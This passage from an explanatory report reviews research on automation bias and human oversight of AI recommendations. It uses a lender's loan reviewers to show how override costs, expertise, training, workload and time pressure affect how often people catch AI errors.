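Suppose she thinks the AI is wrong with probability p. A right override gains her G, a wrong one loses her L, and every override costs her K, which could be a form to fill in, a missed target or an irritated supervisor. Her expected result from overriding is pG − (1 − p)L − K. This is positive, and she overrides, when

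p > (L + K) / (G + L)

If G and L are both 1 and K is zero, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. Raising K to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50 to 75 percent. At K = 1 she never overrides, because even a certain gain of 1 would only equal K. Her formal powers are the same throughout. The Polish job-centre advisers who feared repercussions from their supervisors had formal powers too, but their K was above zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes a reviewer's authority as the absence of any career penalty for overriding when managers measure throughput, which corresponds to K = 0.

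The published model closest to this one is in McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. It treats a recommendation as a default that decision-makers incur a penalty for leaving. One version has the same threshold as above. In the main version, the extra penalty K applies only to overrides that turn out to be wrong, which changes the threshold to (L + K) / (G + L + K). If G and L are both 1, the threshold is 60 percent when K is 0.5 and 67 percent when K is 1. The threshold never reaches 100 percent, so a reviewer who is certain that the recommendation is wrong always overrides it.

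An employer chooses between these versions when it designs its paperwork. Requiring a report after every override can deter a reviewer from overriding the AI even when she knows it is wrong. Being questioned after a bad outcome makes her more cautious, but she can still override the AI when she is sure.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the penalty for overriding a recommendation makes people follow recommendations more and leaves the organisation's results the same or worse, because the organisation loses information that the reviewer had and the AI did not. They also find settings in which giving any recommendation leads to worse results than giving none. The proof assumes that, apart from this penalty, the reviewer and the organisation weigh the two kinds of mistake alike. If they don't, McLaughlin and Spiess accept that some pressure to follow the AI may improve decisions. The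 weaker team above, which spoils eight outputs for every one it corrects, would be an example.

A reviewer's risk of criticism for overriding the AI also probably depends on the direction of the override. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may never face criticism, since nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, a loan officer who approves an applicant against the AI's advice will have to explain any default, while one who refuses an applicant the AI would have approved leaves no failed loan to explain. Reviewers will therefore probably correct the AI's wrong approvals more readily than its wrong refusals, and a single catch rate would hide this difference.

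Some of the reluctance to override the AI may exist even without a supervisor. People tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces the same reluctance if people measure losses against what the AI recommended. Someone who minds losses twice as much as equal gains would need to be 67 percent sure the AI is wrong before overriding it, instead of 50 percent. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the recommendation in cases where the AI is least certain, so that the reviewer has no default to depart from. The reviewer then loses some information, so this makes sense only where the pressure to agree is strong.

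### Why the catch rate changes

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people get worse at supervising a machine that rarely fails. She was writing about process plants, where operators watch automatic controls and take over in an emergency. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time she has to take over. She also needs more skill than usual then, because something unusual has happened.

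Bainbridge also described a problem that practice doesn't remove. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task". That goes too far for loan files, because a reviewer may have information the AI never saw, such as a payslip or a phone call. It is closer to the truth when the reviewer has only the same data as the AI and less time to read it. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and repeatedly ask users for approval. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve.

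Attention matters as well as skill. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation bias and complacency, which roughly means checking an automated system less than it needs. They found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A loan officer who also answers customers' calls will tend to focus on the caller, since the loan file already has the AI's answer on it.

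Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates of about 10 percent can rise to 30 or 40 percent when targets become rare. The paper pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much less willing to report a target, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. It found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

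*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this distinction between ability and willingness to the oversight of AI. Suppose the catch rate of the lender's reviewers falls from 60 to 40 percent. If they have become less able and still spoil 2 percent of the correct outputs, 432 decisions are wrong, more than with no review. If they are as able as before but less willing to object, they also make fewer false overrides. On the standard assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, f drops to about 0.5 percent and 290 decisions are wrong.

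The reluctant reviewers miss 80 more AI errors than before but leave fewer wrong decisions overall. Their reluctance does harm on balance only if missing an error is at least about 1.8 times as bad as making a correct output wrong. That is plausible for a missed tumour but less clearly so for a small loan. A lower catch rate is therefore not enough to show that a change was harmful. K also works through willingness, so it lowers both rates together.

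The search studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Smaller studies in Caruso and colleagues' analysis tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Loan officers seldom find out, because a default can take years and a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Most importantly, finding a shape on a screen is a different task from judging an argument in a file.

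Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 percent of searches and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks might help more than reminders that errors exist. Rewards have some effect on performance, but rarity had a stronger one in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

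One remedy resembles seeding errors, where an organisation places cases with a known wrong output in the review queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one search out of ten. They then tested the effect of adding 50 searches with known targets and telling the students afterwards where the target was. This raised detection in the ordinary searches without adding false alarms. Inserting the extra searches as a single block worked about as well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier experiment with such blocks had also increased false alarms.

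In Becker and colleagues' later experiments, adding targets mainly helped people find other targets that looked like the added ones. If the same holds for files, seeding the queue with misread payslips would do little to help reviewers catch errors about an applicant's identity. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. The students Becker and colleagues tested had no computer's advice to distrust, so the results do not address her concern.

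### What theory predicts for each of the five changes

When reviewers are replaced, the damage may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, a lender could replace its experienced officers one by one, keep its headcount and training budget, and end up with reviewers who had never assessed a loan without the AI. They would probably catch fewer errors and wrongly change more correct outputs. How quickly this happens and whether newcomers trust the AI more than their predecessors did are open questions.

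A stricter escalation path raises K, so theory predicts fewer overrides, both good and bad. It can't predict whether most of the lost overrides would have been good. Bainbridge adds that supervisors who take over also lose skill without practice, so escalating difficult files to senior staff works only while those staff still handle files themselves.

A heavier workload should lower the catch rate, because reviewers have less time and more tasks competing for their attention. The effect on false overrides is uncertain. Hurried reviewers may approve everything, or they may stop reading the AI's reasons and rely on their own first impression. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which operators let the computer do most of the assigning when their load was light, and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. Most people would expect the opposite, and only experiments can show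 how far this finding applies to reviewers of AI.

In theory, training people to recognise errors has a different effect from warning them that errors exist. Bainbridge thought that people retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises, and that the most successful automated systems may need the most training because their operators get so little practice. Practice on realistic errors should raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate. A warning about automation bias may only make reviewers more willing to object. If it raised the lender's catch rate from 60 to 70 percent in this way, the false override rate would be about 3.7 percent under the bell-curve assumption. About 478 decisions would then be wrong, compared with 352 before the warning.

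Reviewers' confidence is a poor sign that their training has worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

A narrower approval boundary gives reviewers more time per file and, if the selection is good, makes errors more common among the files they review. In the favourable case above, 14 percent of the reviewed files contain an error instead of 4 percent, so the catch rate should rise and the calculation probably understates the benefit. But the files left for reviewers are the difficult ones. Bainbridge observed that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and a reviewer who sees only doubtful applications may forget what an ordinary one looks like. Theory does not establish the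 point at which this loss outweighs the extra time.

In practice, changes also tend to happen together. When the lender halves its team, each override takes up a larger share of a reviewer's six minutes, so K rises even if no manager discourages overriding. The formulas give the number of wrong decisions for any combination of rates, but the lender has to measure its own rates.

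## Experiments on who reviews: expertise, training and attitudes to AI

If the lender's experienced loan officers retire and graduates replace them, the team stays the same size but may catch fewer errors. The lender might hope to make up the difference by running a course on AI or hiring people who are comfortable with technology.

Whether that works depends on what competent reviewers need. People often use "competence" to cover three things: the skill to judge the loan without the AI, knowledge of the system's faults (for example, that it misreads income from irregular work), and the confidence to act on their own view when the AI contradicts it. Reviewers may have some of these without the rest. An officer with thirty years in lending may know nothing about the software, and a newcomer who spots a mistake may not dare to change it.

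### Skill at the task

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

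| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestions were right. A hospital that replaced its most experienced readers with novices would therefore notice very little change on those cases, which are usually the majority. If the AI were wrong on 4 percent of cases and these percentages held, the replacement would lower overall accuracy from about 81 to 77 percent, and readers would correct less than half as many of the AI's errors.

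Judging by the same averages, the review may not have been worth having. Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at an image would have got 28 right, or 70 percent. The very experienced radiologists averaged about 71 percent, the moderately experienced about 64 and the inexperienced about 62. Some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect ordinary disagreement, since radiologists often differ over a category.

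The figures are a poor guide to clinical practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The percentages also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done on the twelve difficult cases with no suggestion.

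A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did make that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI, which flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scans that the AI wrongly flagged as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had so few readers that one unusually trusting or stubborn person could have changed these numbers considerably.

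Experience seems to protect reviewers less when the AI fails to flag a problem. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were more likely than their seniors to accept an AI category that was too high, but that errors of omission were similar in all three groups. In a later mammography study, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer, and they spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For the lender, the equivalent would be a forged payslip that the AI does not flag, and senior staff may be little better than new staff at finding it.

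Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants and concluded that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. In one of the studies behind this conclusion, Bond and colleagues asked 30 doctors to interpret heart traces. When an automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 percent among cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 percent among the other doctors. Accuracy fell in much the same way in mammography. The review compares findings without pooling them into one estimate, and almost a third of its studies are from healthcare. Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one of those three, 124 police officers tended to follow recommendations that matched what they already thought, which is confirmation bias.

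### When experts abandon a correct judgement

The pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues used as evidence of strong automation bias used a working AI and gives a lower figure than the mammography study. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked the experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for a common type of DNA sequencing.

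The 38 correct judgements that became wrong with AI assistance were 7 percent of all assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with, so the rate among the remaining estimates must have been higher. However, no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who wrote 26 percent at first and 24 percent a fortnight later may simply have been inconsistent, since pathologists vary widely on this task.

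Rosbach and colleagues also examined which experts relied on the AI most. They scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it completely), and the average was about 0.5. Each step up in experience, such as from under five years to five to ten, was associated with a score 0.06 lower, so the most senior group scored about 0.18 below the most junior. Experts who had been more confident without the AI relied on it slightly less, though that result was borderline statistically significant. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

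These traits predicted reliance on the AI's figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether they also predicted the 38 spoiled judgements. The AI made the experts more accurate on average, so a senior pathologist who moved less towards its figures may have avoided some bad advice but also missed some good advice. This looks like lower willingness to follow the AI, which in the earlier calculation would raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. The result is weaker evidence that experience helps people tell the AI's errors from its correct outputs.

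Skilled reviewers can also give an AI too little weight. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, although extra information about the patient did help them. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, so they counted twice whatever both had drawn from the same image. When an employer chooses which reviewers to keep, their access to extra information may matter more than their years of service. For example, an officer who phones applicants can add information to the AI's recommendation that an officer who only rereads the AI's data may not have.

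### What AI training adds

Doctors who have studied AI still follow bad advice from it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned such doctors to receive either sound or partly wrong diagnostic advice from a large language model, which they could choose whether to use. Those given sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 11.6 points before statistical adjustment.

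The errors still affected the doctors in the trial despite their training. Because both groups had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same eleven points, or they might have lost twenty. The team's next trial tested a behavioural nudge as a remedy in 72 AI-trained physicians, so it can't show whether training helped either.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared people with more and less preparation, though it could not assign preparation at random. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Each person saw ten aircraft under time pressure and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered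 an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

In the headline result, cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. These rates are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled, but both rates were about twice the headline figures.

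Their figures for algorithm aversion, which they describe as rejecting correct advice that contradicted the person's first answer, are 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. The counts don't fit that description. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 trials with an AI. The published total is 516, so it seems to include nearly all of these trials, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The percentages are therefore no evidence that nearly half of either group distrusted good advice.

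It is also unclear whether AI training protected the cadets. They were better at the task, with 77 percent correct in the practice rounds, while the public's 52 percent was little better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the same analysis, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would be misled. The public had also done the experiment in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it.

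Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Members of the public hardly reacted to this information. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so paying attention to the label could not have helped anyone. A loan officer who trusts a supplier's assurances in the same way benefits only if those assurances are true.

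Romeo and Conti conclude that people with high AI literacy rely on AI more appropriately. Much of the evidence comes from a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. People with very little background in AI tended to reject its advice, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those with the most came closest to the right level of reliance. If that pattern is right, a short course could take the lender's staff from distrusting AI to relying on it too much. The evidence at the upper end is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly. The 702 people in the West Point comparison come from the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

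### Knowing where a particular system fails

A loan officer with only general knowledge of AI would not know that the lender's system misreads irregular income. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples with the help of a faulty AI. Of those warned that it could err, 93 percent later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. The warned group estimated that the AI had been wrong 24.4 percent of the time and the others 20.5 percent, but the difference was not reliable. So the warning made people more likely to notice that the AI made mistakes, but may not have given them a better idea of how many.

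Professional training does not necessarily supply this knowledge either. Digital Health Insights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and her colleagues, in which doctors saw an AI classify patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. The doctors failed to notice, and their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study by the same team. Medical skill did little to help them detect an error that was visible only across many patients. Loan officers have the same difficulty, because they see one file at a time.

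Knowledge of the subject can partly make up for a lack of experience. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Dikmen and Burns in which 40 university students evaluated loans with an AI's help. Those who also received information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. Similarly, in a study of 210 nurses and doctors by Kücking and colleagues, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI's false assessment of a wound. Both results favour teaching new reviewers about loans before teaching them about AI. An organisation could teach both together by having trainees work through the system's past errors, but neither study tested that.

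### The confidence to disagree

A reviewer may reach the right answer and still follow the AI's wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents assessed breast images alongside an AI's risk estimate. They chose a BI-RADS category for each image and, separately, how to manage the patient. In 19.4 percent of the cases where they chose the correct category despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened in only 4.3 percent of evaluations. Some residents who could read the image correctly gave way to the AI when the decision had consequences for a patient. They may also have known less about managing patients than about reading images, which would make deferring more reasonable.

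Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came closer to testing willingness alone, because their task took almost no skill. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. They told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

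Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.39 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from an AI. They report that the AI label increased this distance by 22 percent, based on an adjusted estimate of 0.30 points (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. In the lenient version, the average distances were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, which is not a reliable difference.

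The 1.39 matters as much as the 22 percent, because teachers who had the answers in front of them still fell well short of correcting a colleague's three-point error. They would also have missed most of what they left uncorrected under the AI's name if the work had carried a person's name. Replacing the AI with a junior employee who drafts decisions would not remove this under-correction.

The harsh version is roughly like an AI wrongly refusing a loan. If loan officers behaved like these teachers, they would let an unfair refusal stand more often when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. But the teachers were worse at lowering a mark that was too generous than at raising one that was too harsh, whoever had given it. Loan officers, by contrast, have more reason to correct the AI's wrong approvals.

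Teaching experience made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. This is compatible with the mammography results. Experienced radiologists could see things in an image that novices missed, whereas the checklist gave every teacher the same information, so they could all see the error and experience mattered less.

Press coverage has concentrated on which teachers deferred. In the experiment, the AI label made a significant difference among younger teachers, highly educated teachers and those confident with technology. It made no significant difference among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), published by Megalokonomou's own university, states that the first three groups were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The experiment does not quite establish this, because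 a group could also show a large difference if its members were especially good at correcting colleagues. Some of the groups' confidence intervals also overlap, as Goulas and colleagues acknowledge. These results are therefore not a good basis for a manager to pick reviewers by age or enthusiasm for technology.

The paper's explanation for the deference is that teachers saw a strict AI as competent and accountable. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect itself, because teachers rated the marker only after choosing their own mark and may have been justifying that choice. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions.

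### Why attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour

A questionnaire about attitudes to AI might not help a lender screen out credulous reviewers. The Greek teachers would have passed one, since on average they were somewhat unwilling to let an AI grade and doubted that it was ethical. Romeo and Conti describe a similar mismatch between attitudes and behaviour in a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. The radiologists rated advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

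Confidence is not a much better criterion. Romeo and Conti find that it protects reviewers only when they also have the expertise to justify it, and that less experienced clinicians were vulnerable however confident they felt. The pathology experts became more confident on average once they had the AI, and this increase was associated with greater reliance on it. A loan officer may say she is sure of her decisions because the AI usually agrees with her. To find out whether she can disagree with it, the lender would have to record her view before she sees the AI's recommendation, then check what she does when the two conflict.

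### Planted errors, low stakes and short sessions

The lender cannot use these experiments to estimate how many more errors a new team would miss. The AI's advice was wrong in 30 percent of the main mammography cases and about half of the aircraft trials, and every mark the teachers saw was wrong. If an AI erred on only 4 percent of loan files, reviewers would see far fewer errors to remind them to be careful. The research on rare targets suggests that they would then miss a larger share of the errors, but it does not show whether experienced staff would keep their advantage. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than those a real system makes. The pathology study avoided this problem by using a real AI's mistakes, but its 38 spoiled judgements are too few to show much about differences between individuals.

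The stakes were also low. Cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points, and each teacher earned a 50-cent donation to charity. No patient or student suffered from a wrong answer, which may have made people careless. But participants also had no supervisor who might object and no report to write after disagreeing, so in terms of the earlier model, they faced almost no penalty for an override. In a workplace that punishes overrides, experienced staff might notice more errors than newcomers but correct no more of them.

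The median completion time was seven minutes for the teachers' survey and twelve for the cadets'. That is too short to learn how a system tends to behave, as a loan officer might over a year, or to lose skill through months of relying on it. Only studies of real workplaces can follow these changes.

Researchers can randomise the advice people get but not their professional experience, so differences in age, training or who stays in the job could explain part of the gap between senior and junior radiologists. All the participants in these experiments also decided alone, so the results leave out what novices learn from colleagues. When a lender loses its senior officers, its junior staff also lose the people they ask about doubtful files.

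## Experiments on workload, the effort of correcting, and remedies

A loan officer who agrees with the AI can usually click once and open the next file. If she disagrees, she may have to work out the right decision, enter it and explain it. How often she corrects the AI may therefore depend on how her employer designed the form, as well as on how many files are waiting.

### When correcting takes more work than accepting

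Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether extra work puts people off correcting an AI. They paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure. About half only had to mark wrong figures, while the rest also had to enter the right ones. Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a 75 pence bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

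People who had to enter the right figure made significantly fewer corrections than those who only had to click, and missed more of the AI's errors. Beck and colleagues call this a weak tendency and show its size only in a chart. The same people also changed fewer correct suggestions, which more than made up for the missed errors. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other group, or about one more right answer for every seven people. After adjustment for age, attitudes and other traits, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

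The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes effort. The extra step did lower the catch rate, but it also lowered the false override rate, which the report leaves out. The cost-of-override model predicts both effects. Reluctance to do extra work may not be the only reason for them, because someone who has to enter the right figure must look for it in the table and may then discover that the AI had it right.

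Many override forms similarly let people accept a recommendation with one click but require a written justification to reject it. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would also correct less if rejecting an AI's recommendation meant extra documentation, but they can't tell from their experiment. A written justification probably deters people more than typing a number does, since a supervisor may read it and disagree.

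They suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections. At the lender, an officer would mark a refusal as doubtful with one click, and a colleague would write up the case. The officer would then spend the same effort whichever way she decided, but the lender would have to pay for the colleague's time.

Another option is to require reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or reject a suggestion. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, compared two groups of university students, 129 in total, who had each written a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were deliberately flawed. One, for example, cited invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones, while those who also had to explain every decision accepted 41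 percent. Having to explain did not make students more likely to reject sound suggestions. They accepted 86 percent of them, compared with 81 percent in the other group.

This result is better than the one from a one-sided form, although many of the students' reasons were superficial and they still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Writing reasons also takes time. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for recording when clinicians override an AI, says that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation is intolerable when a system makes dozens of recommendations an hour. If the lender's officers spent one minute explaining each decision, 80 files would take 80 minutes, a sixth of the working day.

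### Sceptical reviewers and hard-to-see errors

At least a week before the task, 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The sceptics missed fewer of the AI's errors and were more accurate, though they also changed more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. These results support screening reviewers by attitude more strongly than the evidence from the Greek teachers does, who deferred to AI grading despite their doubts about it.

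However, most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which gives an advantage to people who tend to doubt them. Suppose sceptics catch errors at a rate 10 percentage points higher than other people, and wrongly change correct outputs at a rate 2 points higher. In the experiment, 100 sceptics would correct 40 more errors and spoil 6 more correct suggestions. In the lender's 10,000 files, where the AI is wrong on 4 percent, sceptics would also correct 40 more errors but spoil 192 more correct recommendations. A lender that hired sceptics because of this experiment could end up with worse decisions.

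The type of error mattered much more than the extra work. People corrected 82 percent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 percent of errors when seeing the mistake required understanding the rules for classifying emissions. Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. A lender whose officers don't know its lending rules well is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by redesigning the form or paying for accuracy.

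### What time pressure does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve logic puzzles by prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it recommended a wrong medicine or one that worked less well. In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants had a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and others had no timer.

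| When people saw the AI's answer | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| After giving their own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

The timer clearly increased reliance on bad advice when the AI's answer came first. Swaroop and colleagues call the increase marginal among people who answered before seeing the AI's answer. Overall accuracy fell only from 77 to 74 percent when the AI's answer came first, because the AI also prevented mistakes that hurried people would otherwise have made. Among people with no AI, the timer cut accuracy from 66 to 51 percent.

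In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and their reliance on bad advice did not rise significantly. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed. If loan officers do the same, they could keep rushing after a busy month's backlog is cleared, though five-minute blocks are weak evidence for that.

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure. The experts had a ten-second limit on half of the images. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the limit and 19 of 280 without it. The resulting errors averaged 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI's figures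 when time was short, whether those figures were right or wrong.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, also found more reliance without a significant rise in accepted errors. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could then change their own. They changed 17.7 percent of their answers when they had two seconds to look and 14.8 percent when they had ten.

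The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's initial accuracy by 44 percent after two seconds' viewing and by 31 percent after ten. Accuracy on the pairs it got wrong, averaged over first and final answers, was also lower when people had less time to look. Time pressure can therefore reduce the share of errors people catch without making them more deferential, because they see less of the case.

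*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust", citing Hua and colleagues among others. That description is reasonable for reliance in general, which includes following good advice, but the evidence that hurried people accept more of an AI's errors is mixed.

One reason is that the experiments differ in how much people need the AI. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people did not depend on automation more under high time pressure. It attributes this partly to the much stronger pressure used in earlier studies. Its participants also had little reason to rely on the system, because their task was fairly easy and they were more accurate without the system, which was right only 85 percent of the time.

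Which answer comes first also matters. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people judged a case before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. People in a hurry seem to stay with the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own.

### More files, harder files and divided attention

A countdown on each case does not simulate a heavy caseload well. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel time pressure from the number of specimens, not from a timer on each one. An officer with 80 files can spend two minutes on an easy application and fifteen on a difficult one, which a countdown would prevent. She also works for eight hours, while most people finished Swaroop and colleagues' task in under 40 minutes. These experiments may therefore overstate the effect of time pressure on a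 single file and miss the effect of a long day.

A narrower approval boundary can leave officers with fewer but harder files. In Hua and colleagues' study, participants switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 percent of the cases where they had been guessing and 6.7 percent of those where they had felt certain. Harder files could therefore make officers defer to the system more, even if they have plenty of time.

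Divided attention is a separate problem. An officer with only 40 straightforward files may still miss errors if she also has to answer customers' calls. Rosbach and colleagues note, however, that automation bias also occurs when people do a single task, perhaps because the AI's output is hard to verify. Extra staff would help an officer with too many files, but not one who doesn't understand her files. An officer who keeps being interrupted may mainly need someone else to take the calls.

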